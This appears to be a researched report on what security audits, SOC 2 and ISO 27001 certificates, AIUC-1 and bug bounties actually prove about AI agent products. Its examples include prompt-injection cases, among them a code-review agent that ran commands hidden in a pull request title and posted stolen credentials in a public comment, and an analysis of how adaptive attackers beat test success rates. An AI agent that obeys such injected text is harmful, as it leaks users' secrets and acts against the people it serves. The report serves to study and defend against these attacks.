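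An audited project can still have many undiscovered vulnerabilities. One maintainer told Trail of Bits that their project had undergone a security audit the year before, followed by countless AI-generated reports from strangers. Patch the Planet then found nine new vulnerabilities in four days. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs, 64 proposed code changes and 51 filed issues across 19 projects in the first week. The engineers used AI models such as GPT-5.5-Cyber, so a week of auditing in 2026 is hard to compare with a week in 2024. Old audits also go out of date faster because attackers can use powerful models too.

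### How much is a clean result worth?

A security audit that finds a working attack proves that the agent product has a flaw, but an audit that finds none proves much less. For prompt injection, it is possible to estimate roughly how much a clean result proves.

Suppose that testers make 100 attempts at prompt injection and every one fails. Call the chance that a single attempt succeeds *p*. If *p* is the same for each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance that all 100 fail is (1 − *p*)^100. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

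(1 − *p*)^100 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295

If 100 attack attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. At any higher rate, all 100 would fail less than 5% of the time. The rule of three approximates this upper bound by dividing 3 by the number of attempts. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 attempts with no successes, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

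Suppose the true success rate of an attack is 1%. A test of 100 attempts then has a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of finding nothing wrong. An attacker who makes 100 attempts at the same product has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Every person who asks an agent to summarise a malicious page gives the attacker another attempt without extra work. Even at a success rate of 0.1%, an attack on a page that 10,000 people's agents read would succeed against ten of them on average.

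These figures rest on assumptions that favor the product: each attempt has the same chance of success, no result affects another, the testers' attacks resemble real ones, the testers notice every successful attack, and the product doesn't change afterwards.

Test attacks are often not independent, because many are variants of the same scenario. When Anthropic launched its Claude extension for the Chrome browser in August 2025, it tested 123 cases representing 29 attack scenarios, as PPC Land reports. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them. If all 123 had failed instead, counting them as independent attempts would give an upper bound of 2.4% on the attack success rate. But if the cases within each scenario were near-copies that always succeeded or failed together, there would be only 29 independent attempts, and the bound would be 9.8%. The correct bound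 would lie somewhere between, and a reader who saw only the number 123 couldn't tell where.

The calculation is even less reliable against an adaptive attacker, who learns from each failure and tries something else. A 1% success rate can mean that every attack works one time in a hundred, or that one attack in a hundred always works and the rest never do. Testers who pick attacks at random will see the same 1% in either case. In the second case, an attacker who finds the one that works can use it on every user and succeed every time. The misspelled Comet exploit suggests that the second case is at least partly right, since a trivial change to the wording decided whether the attack worked.

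Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5 point in the same direction. No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, which would put the upper bound on the attack success rate at about 2.3% if each scenario counted as one independent attempt. But in the harder coding test, the trained attacker beat the same model in every scenario. Browsing and coding are different tasks, so the contrast isn't entirely due to the attacker, but the browser result still doesn't put a bound on what a determined attacker could do. According to the security company Aikido's summary, the International AI Safety Report 2026 found that attackers could break many major models of 2025 with relatively few attempts.

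This arithmetic does not apply to a flaw like the one in LiteLLM's login, because reading the code is enough to tell whether the gateway stores users' details under the whole token.

### What a report can support

The LiteLLM notice is a good example of a claim readers can use because it names the flaw, the setting that exposes it and the version that fixes it. A company that runs the gateway can compare its version and settings with the notice to find out whether this attack would work. Because the code is open, the company can also check whether the fix does what Dholakia and Jaffer describe.

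The OpenClaw audit provides nearly as much information, including a count of flaws by severity and the two releases that contain the repairs. For Comet, readers have detailed evidence that five attacks worked in April 2025, but no version number for the software tested. The evidence that the repairs worked before launch comes from Perplexity. For the 25 projects that Ada Logics reviewed, readers know only that each review took four hours.

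Prompt injection findings go out of date fastest, but auditors can help vendors keep testing for them. Trail of Bits says it leaves clients with test programs they can keep running after the engagement ends. A vendor that reruns those attacks on every release, and keeps adding new ones, will know whether an old weakness has returned. Without this retesting, the report is evidence only about the version the auditors examined.

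## What does a compliance certificate establish, and does it matter who pays the auditor?

A compliance certificate shows that an outside accountant or certification body examined how an organisation manages security and accepted what it found. It is not evidence that the organisation's agent would resist a malicious web page. It also matters who pays the auditor. The best evidence for this is an experiment with factories in India, where auditors reported far more honestly once the factories stopped choosing and paying them.

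### What the auditor signs

Accountants write SOC 2 reports under rules set by the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. A report covers a company's controls, the things it does routinely to protect data, such as closing an employee's accounts on the day they leave. The company describes its system and lists its controls, and the accountant compares them with the AICPA's criteria for security and, if the company wants, for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy.

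In a Type I report, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a single date. A Type II report covers a period, usually three to twelve months, and adds an opinion on whether the controls worked during that period. For the rule about departing employees, a Type I examiner would check that the rule made sense. A Type II examiner would also check when the company closed the accounts of a sample of people who left. Type II is much better evidence, because a company can write good rules the week before a Type I examination.

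ISO 27001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages information security, including how it identifies risks, chooses controls and reviews them. A certification body audits the organisation and issues a certificate, normally for three years with a smaller audit each year. The certificate names the activities it covers, but the controls that apply are listed in a separate document, the statement of applicability, which companies often keep private.

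The word "certificate" suits ISO 27001 better than SOC 2. The AICPA insists that a SOC 2 report is not a certification, a point its assurance chief discussed on a Journal of Accountancy podcast. A company can mention its SOC 2 report on its website even if the accountant listed failures or gave an unfavourable opinion. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* explains that only specified parties who understand the system are meant to read these reports, so a large customer may see the tests and exceptions behind the badge shown to the public.

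### Why neither covers prompt injection

Both schemes leave the choice of controls largely to the company. Suppose an agent vendor lists "we test every release for prompt injection" as one of its controls. A Type II examiner would pick some releases and ask for the test records. If the records existed, the examiner would conclude that the control worked, even if one in ten attacks succeeded in every test. The examiner doesn't have to attempt an attack. Under ISO 27001, the vendor could also record prompt injection as a risk it has decided to accept.

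Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* also puts prompt injection and unauthorised agent actions outside SOC 2's scope. SOC 2 is still useful for agents, because a vendor may hold the access keys to thousands of mailboxes, and one careless employee could expose them all. A good Type II report is evidence about that danger. But far more agent vendors publicise a compliance standard than an outside test, so a buyer may have no other evidence.

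The criteria may soon change. The AICPA opened a consultation on them in late October 2026 (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*), with comments open until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). KPMG expects the new criteria to cover emerging technologies such as AI. Auditors may then ask more about how a company governs its AI, but they will still mostly examine records unless the criteria require actual attacks.

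### LiteLLM's two credentials

In early 2026, LiteLLM, the open-source gateway discussed above, advertised on its page for business customers that it was SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001 certified, according to TechInformed. On one day at the end of March, programmers and their automated systems downloaded the gateway about 3.5 million times.

The trouble started on 19 March 2026, when attackers used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of Trivy, a free security scanner maintained by Aqua Security. LiteLLM ran Trivy automatically in its release process without requiring a known version. It also kept its release credentials in environment variables, settings that programs running in the same process can read.

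On 24 March, two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, appeared on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. They stole cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets from the machines that installed them. Version 1.82.8 ran its malicious code every time Python started. The malware might have gone unnoticed for longer if a bug in it had not crashed machines. The researcher Callum McMahon's firm reported it, and PyPI blocked the two versions after about 40 minutes. LiteLLM replaced the affected credentials, paused new releases and hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate. It said its hosted service and official Docker image were unaffected.

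### The allegations against Delve

Two days later, TechCrunch's *Delve did the security compliance on LiteLLM* (2026) reported that LiteLLM had obtained its credentials through Delve, a startup already in serious trouble. Delve sells software that gathers audit evidence, and it connects customers with auditors.

Only days before the attack on LiteLLM, an anonymous author published *Delve* (deepdelver, 2026), a long accusation against the company Delve. Deepdelver claims to work for a current or former client and to have investigated with people at other client companies after a publicly accessible spreadsheet exposed clients' audit reports. According to deepdelver, Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions itself, willing audit firms signed them, and different clients received nearly identical reports.

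Much of the accusation concerns what clients saw on the platform. They could adopt ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place, three ready-made security incidents, and a standard list of ten risks. A public "trust page" listed security measures before the client had done any work. The page for deepdelver's own company listed a penetration test, though the company had only had a vulnerability scan.

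If deepdelver's report is correct, Delve first asked $15,000 for SOC 2, then lowered the price to $6,000 and included ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the whole $6,000 went to the penetration test, it would pay $30 an hour, which seems too little for qualified specialists to do the work.

Delve denied the accusation on 20 March. It said it doesn't conduct audits or issue fake reports, that only independent licensed auditors issue the final opinions, and that customers can bring their own auditor. Four days later, on the day of the malicious LiteLLM releases, it offered customers free re-audits and penetration tests. On 30 March LiteLLM announced, without mentioning Delve, that it would seek both credentials again with Vanta, another compliance platform, and was looking for independent auditors.

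In early April, Delve said an internal investigation had found evidence of a breach by a malicious actor posing as a customer. It then confirmed that it had parted ways with Y Combinator, the startup investor that had backed it. Its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, apologised for operational gaps and promised a new network of auditors, according to an account published by Infinity Compliance. On 9 April, *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), in MIT's student newspaper The Tech, still described the claims as allegations, and Delve had by then admitted to gaps but not to fraud.

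Delve's switch to a new auditor network casts some doubt on the claim that nothing was wrong with the old one, though a company losing customers might replace its auditors anyway. Deepdelver is anonymous and plainly angry, but others can check the leaked reports. The claim that the reports were nearly identical therefore looks better supported than the claim that particular people at Delve knowingly committed fraud, which depends on what they intended.

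### Would a sound certificate have stopped the attack?

Two claims circulated about LiteLLM, and either could be true without the other. One was that even genuine certificates would not have prevented the attack, and the other was that its certificates may have been unsound.

SOC 2 is supposed to cover policies on software dependencies, as TechCrunch noted, but malware can still get through. Apostol makes the same point about audits and poisoned dependencies in *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach*. LiteLLM blamed the extent of the damage on a shared build environment, long-lasting release credentials and the unfixed version of Trivy. An examiner who looked closely at how LiteLLM released software could have questioned all three. A sound examination would probably have made the attack somewhat less likely, without ruling it out.

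The breach is also poor evidence for the second claim, since attackers break into carefully audited companies too. The reasons to doubt certificates obtained through Delve would be the same if they had attacked a different gateway. Neither TechInformed nor Apostol describes anyone examining LiteLLM's own reports, so it is unclear whether these resembled the alleged templates. A customer who had relied on LiteLLM's reports in March had good reason to ask for new ones, but no proof that the old ones were false.

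### Pressure on honest auditors

Auditors can have an incentive to be lenient even when nobody commits fraud. Dozens of companies now sell software for SOC 2, according to the Journal of Accountancy, and some promise results within weeks or even hours. Most can't sign a report because they are not accounting firms, so some refer their customers to networks of accountants, often small firms. These accountants may stop getting referrals if they ask too many questions.

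Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, said of some firms' reports that "they're all exactly the same, with a different client logo on it". O'Brien and the other critics quoted in the article work for firms that compete with the cheap providers, so they have an interest in saying this. But the AICPA evidently thinks the problem is real. *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, in the Journal of Accountancy, describes new instructions for peer review, the system in which accountants inspect each other's work.

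One completed SOC 2 file is often not enough to show that a firm reused a template. The AICPA therefore advises reviewers who see warning signs to compare the risk assessments, sample sizes and test procedures in several files, often about five. If these are identical because the firm didn't adapt its work to each client, the reviewer should class the engagements as "nonconforming", which can lead to an outside check of the firm's later work. The test is sensible, but it happens after customers have already relied on the reports.

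A buyer can also research the audit firm. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Rubbinaccio, 2026) explains that the compliance-software company Secureframe collected 24,041 peer review records and identified 261 firms that perform SOC 2 audits. Still, few people who install an agent will research the firm that did the audit.

Clients can be part of the problem. Deepdelver says the author's company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because it didn't have time to rewrite them. The company needed the certificate to sell its product. An auditor who objected would have made trouble for a paying customer.

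### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy for this problem in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, which required certain factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. As with SOC 2, each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

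The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed several things together:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, so a factory could not reward a favourable result.
- Independent engineers revisited a random sample of factories and repeated the measurements, which the study calls back-checks.
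- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke). The back-checks put the true share at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, as one would expect if they were choosing a convenient number.

By these figures, a clean report was weak evidence that a factory complied. Of every 100 factories, 59 broke the limit, but auditors reported 7 and passed the other 93. If all 7 were really over the limit, then 52 of the 93 that passed were too, or 56%. A clean report would have lowered a neighbour's estimate of the chance that the factory was over the limit only from 59% to 56%.

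The new arrangement made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. In response, the factories cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly among the worst polluters. The drop matters because more honest auditing could have improved the paperwork without reducing pollution.

Something similar is likely in software, where auditors also depend on repeat business from the companies they examine, and the customers who rely on the result usually can't check it. But Duflo and colleagues changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so their experiment can't show which change had the most effect. Having someone other than the vendor pay the auditor might achieve little if nobody repeated the auditor's tests.

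A second examiner can easily pull the same access records or reread the same code, but would find it harder to tell whether a prompt injection result was dishonest or just unlucky. Gujarat also had a regulator that could require factories to participate. SOC 2 has no such regulator, so a vendor that disliked randomly assigned auditors could decline.

The Gujarat experiment is relevant to SOC 2 because it shows that letting companies pay their own auditors can badly corrupt the results, and that changing the arrangement can help. It doesn't establish that SOC 2 auditors lie as often as Gujarat's did. The 7% and 59% figures come from one industry in one state, and a large accounting firm has more reputation to lose than a small pollution laboratory.

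### Why dishonest companies may want a badge most

Benjamin Edelman found a different problem in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), a study of websites with seals of approval. The best-known seal came from TRUSTe, which certified sites' privacy practices. Edelman compared certified sites with ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested sites for problems like harmful downloads and unwanted email.

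SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the sites with a TRUSTe seal as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the other popular sites in the sample. The difference remained when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites, so it isn't fully explained by shops being both riskier than hobby pages and more likely to buy a seal.

The explanation is adverse selection. A well-known, honest shop gains little from a seal because visitors already trust it, while a dubious shop gains a lot. Thorough checks keep dubious shops out, but when a certifier checks very little, they are its most eager customers. Sites with a seal from BBBOnline, a TRUSTe competitor with somewhat stricter requirements, were slightly more trustworthy than average. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission accused TRUSTe of skipping more than 1,000 of the annual rechecks it had promised, and TRUSTe settled the case.

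This applies only partly to agent vendors. Adverse selection depends on a badge being optional, and SOC 2 is nearly compulsory for selling software to large companies. If good and bad vendors all have a SOC 2 report, having one neither distinguishes them nor is a warning sign. The effect seems more likely in add-on registries, where an unknown author might gain a lot from a cheap "verified" label. Edelman also measured whether sites mistreat visitors, while an agent with a serious security flaw may come from an honest vendor.

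### AIUC-1, a certificate for agents

Newer schemes try to close the gap in what certificates cover. The most prominent is AIUC-1, launched in 2025 by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for AI agents. It has more than 50 controls covering areas such as security, reliability and privacy. Unlike the older schemes, it includes attacks on the agent.

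| Scheme | What outsiders examine | How often | Do they attack the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | The design of a company's controls | On one date | Not required |
| SOC 2 Type II | The design of the controls and whether they worked | Over a period, usually three to twelve months | Not required |
| ISO 27001 | How an organisation manages security risks | Every three years, with smaller yearly audits | Not required |
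| AIUC-1 | Controls for a particular agent, and the agent's behaviour | Controls yearly, behaviour quarterly | Yes |

Zeltser explains that outside audit firms gather evidence and write the reports, while AIUC does the technical testing. Schellman was the first approved auditor. Sensiba, which has provisional approval, also lists Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as auditors. Sensiba describes examining code, settings and logs, and sending an agent thousands of hostile prompts.

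Thousands of attempts every three months would be a serious test if they weren't mostly near-copies of each other. But a buyer who sees only the certificate doesn't learn how many of the attempts succeeded. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

Buyers also need to check the scope. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which product to submit and which tools and data flows to include. A company with several agents could certify the one with the fewest permissions and display the badge on its home page. Documents alone can satisfy some controls in the safety and society categories.

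### Who profits from AIUC-1?

AIUC wrote the framework, approves the auditors, runs the attacks, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes possible. Zeltser compares this arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. Under ISO 27001, by contrast, a separate accreditation body approves the certification bodies.

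AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives the company a reason to be strict, because it may have to pay for the damage if it certifies and insures a weak agent. This is a good argument, and the incentive resembles the Gujarat scheme's bonus for accuracy. But certification fees arrive immediately, while claims may come years later or never. The incentive is also weaker if many certified vendors don't buy insurance, if other insurers carry most of the losses, or if the harm falls on users whom the policy doesn't cover.

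AIUC-1 compares less well with the other parts of the Gujarat reform. The vendor still chooses its auditor. The quarterly tests resemble back-checks because they can reveal a problem that the annual audit missed, but the company that runs them also sells the certificate.

Several of AIUC-1's supporters also have more than one interest in it. Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, contributed to the standard and now lists AIUC-1 certificates in its public registry. KPMG has a certified AI product and joined the group that develops the standard. Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors, announced that its own agents were certified and that auditors could use its platform for AIUC-1 audits. The announcement quotes praise from Schellman's chief executive and an AIUC co-founder. Such connections are common when a standard is new, because the people who understand the subject also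 sell services in it, but they make endorsements from within this group weak evidence.

Investors are more convinced. AIUC started with $15 million (Fortune, 2025) and had raised $40 million by September 2026 (Neely, 2026, *AIUC $40m*). Neely, a consultant, argues that pressure from insurance premiums improves vendors' conduct faster than any framework document. This is plausible but still a prediction. A useful test would compare certified agents with similar uncertified ones, counting successful attacks and insurance claims over several years. The scheme launched in 2025, so there has hardly been time to collect that evidence.

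On 19 October 2026, AIUC and the much more established AICPA announced a joint certification, which they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1, according to *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026). The combination makes sense because each scheme covers risks that the other largely leaves out.

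The AICPA's professional rules and peer reviews may give AIUC-1 some of the outside supervision it has lacked. But combining the two schemes doesn't by itself change who selects and pays the auditor, a weakness of both. The partnership also gives the AICPA a stake in the success of a product whose auditors it helps supervise.

### Levels of assurance

Another approach is to state how much confidence an audit deserves, so that readers don't equate a two-week review with a year of close inspection. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, for audits of companies that develop the most advanced AI. AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems. Higher levels require more access to the company's private information and more work to verify what it tells the auditors. At AAL-4, verification is continuous and designed to hold up even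 if the company is trying to deceive the auditors.

The levels measure the strength of the evidence, not how safe the company is, so even an AAL-4 audit could reveal terrible security. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier developers generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. The top two levels are harder to reach, partly because auditors would need methods that don't yet exist.

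Their proposal requires independence at every level. Auditors should disclose their financial ties to the company, and the terms of the engagement should keep the company from steering the result. This is more realistic than barring companies from paying their auditors, since somebody has to pay for the work. But in Gujarat, everyone already knew that the factories paid their auditors, and the reports were still wrong, so disclosure looks like the weaker remedy.

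Brundage and colleagues had large AI developers in mind. A volunteer project with two maintainers could not support a continuous audit, but a simpler version of their idea would still be useful for agent infrastructure. For example, a SOC 2 Type I report describes a company's controls on one date, largely from documents the company supplied. If a vendor stated this beside its compliance badge, readers would understand much better what they were relying on.

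## What does a funded bug bounty add, and what does it miss?

A funded bug bounty gives outsiders a reason to keep looking for flaws after an audit has ended, and it pays them only when they find one. Bounties have a good record in conventional software such as web browsers. They work less well for prompt injection, partly because some vendors won't pay for attacks that work only occasionally. A vendor can also pay for a serious flaw without warning its users, and a bounty leaves no record of how hard anyone looked.

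### One report, from submission to disclosure

In October 2025, the security researcher Aonan Guan reported a flaw in Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic agent that checks code changes proposed on the code-hosting site GitHub for vulnerabilities. The attack needed only instructions written in plain view in the title of a proposed change. The agent read the title, ran the commands in it, found credentials and posted them in a public comment.

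The report went through HackerOne, which hosts Anthropic's bounty. The rules Anthropic published in May 2026 require a researcher to supply a working demonstration and steps to reproduce the flaw. If two people report the same flaw, only the first gets paid. Several flaws with one underlying cause earn one bounty.

Staff at the vendor or the bounty platform then triage the report, checking that the flaw is real, new and in scope. Anthropic now promises to acknowledge a report within three business days. In Guan's case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, the company asked whether the attack could also steal GitHub access tokens, and it could. These tokens can let a thief change a project's code.

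The vendor then rates the flaw's severity, which normally determines the bounty. Anthropic rated this flaw critical, at 9.3, and raised the score to 9.4 after confirming that tokens were at risk, but it paid Guan $100 in November.

To repair the flaw, Anthropic blocked only one command, `ps`, which lists the programs running on a machine, and added to the security advice in its documentation. Guan told SecurityWeek, a trade news site, that the attack would still work in principle with different wording, because the tool still had many other commands available, though it only needed to review code. Guan did not try to build a full bypass.

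Vendors have a lot of control over the last step, disclosure. Anthropic supports a researcher's right to publish but asks researchers to disclose nothing until it gives written confirmation, and it sets no deadline for doing so. OpenAI's 2024 terms set a target of 90 days for giving permission. Both companies offer a safe harbour in return, though Anthropic keeps the right to decide who acted in good faith.

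### How a bounty differs from an audit

Auditors are paid for their time, so the three person-weeks that Trail of Bits spent on OpenClaw would have cost the same if the testers had found nothing. Readers would still have known how much time specialists had spent looking. A bounty costs little when nobody finds anything, so a small vendor can afford to offer one. But a year without a valid report could mean that 500 skilled people tried and failed, or that nobody tried.

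Paying only for results also affects where people search. An auditor can be paid to spend two days confirming that a dull piece of permission code works, but a bounty hunter earns nothing for the same work and so has reason to look for flaws that are quick to find and easy to demonstrate. Bounty hunters usually see only what a customer sees, unless the code is public.

A bounty can attract people no vendor would have thought to hire. It can also cover a new version on the day it is released, which is a big advantage for agents because they change too often for a yearly audit to keep up. Outsiders found serious flaws in both Comet and LiteLLM that the published accounts of the products' audits didn't include.

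Vendors could learn more about the searching from duplicate reports. Suppose one group of researchers finds 20 flaws and a second group, working separately, finds 15, of which 10 are the same. The second group has found half of the first group's flaws. If it found half of all the flaws, there are 30 in total:

20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together, the two groups know of 25 different flaws out of an estimated total of 30, so about five remain. If they had only one flaw in common, the estimated total would be 300. The estimate is usually too low because both groups tend to find the easy flaws, but it is better than having no estimate. Readers can calculate it only if the vendor publishes its duplicate reports.

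A bounty isn't necessarily continuous either. In July 2026, GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026). Google temporarily stopped taking reports about product vulnerabilities through its reward programme for open-source software, according to SecurityWeek. Anthropic moved in the other direction in May 2026, closing its separate disclosure programme to new reports and sending researchers to the paid bounty instead (Anthropic, 2026).

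### The record in ordinary software

The best early evidence comes from *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013), which examined three years of bounties for Chrome and Firefox.

| Browser | Total cost | Bounties paid | Average bounty | Share of patched flaws in security advisories that came from the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | About $580,000 | 501 | About $1,160 | 28% |
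| Firefox | About $570,000 | 190 | About $3,000 | 24% |

Each programme cost about $190,000 a year. Finifter and colleagues concluded that this compared well with the cost of hiring full-time security researchers. Their conclusion is hard to dispute, since the bounties accounted for roughly a quarter of the flaws each company patched and announced in its browser. The other three-quarters were found in other ways, so neither company could have relied on its bounty alone.

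Chrome's bounty program got far more reports than Firefox's for the same money. Chrome paid modest sums for most flaws and offered a few very large rewards, while Firefox paid a fixed amount. The pricing may have helped, but the browsers also differed in their code and in how many flaws there were to find, so the comparison doesn't show which scheme is better.

Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2017) later studied how interest in a bounty changes over time, using 35 public HackerOne programmes, in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*. After a researcher has found several flaws in a product, the next one is harder to find, and the rewards don't rise fast enough to compensate. New programmes still have easy flaws, so researchers have good reason to move on to them. A vendor therefore needs new researchers more than it needs extra effort from existing ones.

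In *Hacking for Good* (2021), Sridhar and Ng also used HackerOne data and found that programmes receive fewer valid reports as they age. A programme that has run for three years may therefore have had a few busy months followed by a long quiet period. A decline could also mean that the product has fewer flaws left, but the number of reports alone isn't enough to tell.

Sridhar and Ng estimated that raising rewards by 10% brings in only 1% to 2% more valid reports, a price elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2. Many researchers evidently care about reputation, learning or enjoyment of the work. But the estimate covers only the number of reports, and a large reward might still persuade a few exceptional people to spend months on a difficult target.

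These results should carry over fairly well to ordinary flaws in agent infrastructure, at least for famous products. They are less likely to apply to a small MCP server. Chrome and Firefox had millions of users and offered a lot of prestige, while a bounty on an obscure connector might attract nobody.

### What the large agent vendors pay for

OpenAI used to exclude problems with model behaviour from its bug bounty. In its 2024 terms, it argued that they weren't separate bugs that engineers could fix directly, and it sent researchers to a form where reports earned no reward. On 25 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a second programme, the Safety Bug Bounty, which pays for reports of some of these problems. It covers outside text that hijacks a user's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak private information. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*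 lists the Atlas browser, Codex, MCP integrations and ChatGPT's connectors among the products covered.

OpenAI now pays researchers who report agent hijacking, but the rewards are fairly low. At launch, its Safety programme paid at most $7,500, and to earn that much a researcher had to report a severe, consistently reproducible problem and recommend how to deal with it.

The much larger figure in the news comes from OpenAI's security programme, which covers conventional vulnerabilities. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT or Codex can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000. An exceptional one can earn $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses for a good report and a record of earlier finds. OpenAI introduced the $100,000 ceiling in 2025, raising it from $20,000 (ITPro, *OpenAI announces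 five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*).

The more useful change in November was lower down the scale, where the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. By Sridhar and Ng's estimate, quadrupling a reward would increase valid reports by only about 15% to 32%, though increases that large are very unusual. OpenAI also set aside money for short campaigns on newly launched features, which is sensible because researchers prefer new targets.

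Maximum rewards are a poor guide to what researchers usually earn. Quinn, in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*, checked the public figures a few days after the Safety programme opened. That programme had paid for two reports, with an average payout of $500. The security programme had rewarded 417 flaws, and its average payout over the previous three months was $590.95, when its advertised maximum was $100,000. The November increase has probably raised that average, but a typical payment is still likely to be a small fraction of the maximum.

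The other large vendors organise their bounties differently. Google opened a reward programme for AI products in October 2025, and Microsoft has one for its Copilot assistants. The table gives the terms as of the dates shown, but vendors revise them often.

| Programme | Agent attacks that qualify | Reward | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty, March 2026 | Outside text that hijacks an agent at least half the time; harmful flaws in connectors and MCP integrations | Up to $7,500 | Jailbreaks, which private campaigns sometimes cover |
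| OpenAI security programme, November 2026 | Conventional vulnerabilities in products such as ChatGPT and Codex | Up to $30,000 for most critical flaws, and $172,000 for an exceptional one with bonuses | Model behaviour with no direct security effect, under the 2024 terms |
| Anthropic bug bounty, May 2026 | Flaws in infrastructure and code; the policy doesn't mention prompt injection by name | Varies; $100 at Anthropic's discretion if a report only changes the documentation | Jailbreaks, harmful content, hallucinations, dependency hijacking |
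| Google AI programme, October 2025 | Attacks that make an AI product alter a victim's account or leak private data | Up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | Jailbreaks and most complaints about content |
| Microsoft Copilot programme, 2025 | Flaws in Copilot products, rated on a severity scale written for AI | $250 to $30,000 | Attacks that affect only the attacker |

Anthropic's terms are the most ambiguous. They exclude "model content and responses", which could cover prompt injection, since an agent that obeys a malicious web page is, in a sense, giving a bad response. Yet the company accepted Guan's report and rated it critical. A researcher would have to guess from cases like this that an injection counts once it leads to stolen credentials.

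Some of Anthropic's other exclusions concern the harness. In one mode, Claude Code edits files without asking, and other software on the machine may then run those files. Anthropic considers that the user's responsibility. It was also working on a general fix for ways around Claude Code's approval prompt, and warned that it would probably close new reports as duplicates if the fix would cover them. Both positions are defensible, but they mean that several people can report a real weakness without increasing the number of bounties paid.

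Because terms like these exclude dependency hijacking, a researcher who reported a danger like the compromised scanner behind LiteLLM's malicious March releases might earn nothing.

### The trouble with "at least half the time"

OpenAI pays for a hijacking attack only if it is reproducible at least 50% of the time. Someone has to check each report, and an attack that worked once on a researcher's computer may never work again. The minimum success rate also excludes reports from people who repeat an attack many times and submit a recording of the one time it worked.

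But the rule excludes attacks that would be very useful to a criminal. Take one that succeeds 10% of the time. The chance that it fails 20 times in a row, if the tries are independent, is 0.9^20, or about 12%. So the chance of at least one success in 20 tries is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

Sending 20 emails costs an attacker almost nothing. If the attack is placed on a web page that 1,000 people ask their agents to summarise, it will succeed against about 100 of them. In Anthropic's harder coding test with safeguards on, the average attack success rate was also far below OpenAI's threshold, but the attacker succeeded at least once in nearly every scenario.

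The threshold is also hard to apply near the boundary. If an attack works 60% of the time and the person checking it tries it ten times, there is about a one in six chance that it will succeed four times or fewer and appear to fail the rule. OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify how many tries the checker makes.

A better rule would be based on how many tries an attacker needs and how much damage one success does. An attack that works 10% of the time has a 99.5% chance of working at least once in 50 tries, and a script can easily make that many. The vendor could pay less for such an attack than for one that works 90% of the time. OpenAI has some discretion, since its programme has another category for harmful agent actions and the company may pay for other flaws case by case. But researchers would still have good reason not to spend a week on an unreliable attack.

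### What other companies accept, and why they refuse the rest

Among the 264 AI companies in their survey, Piao and colleagues counted how often policies put each kind of AI flaw in or out of scope. These are some of the results:

| Kind of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data the attacker shouldn't see | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
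| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

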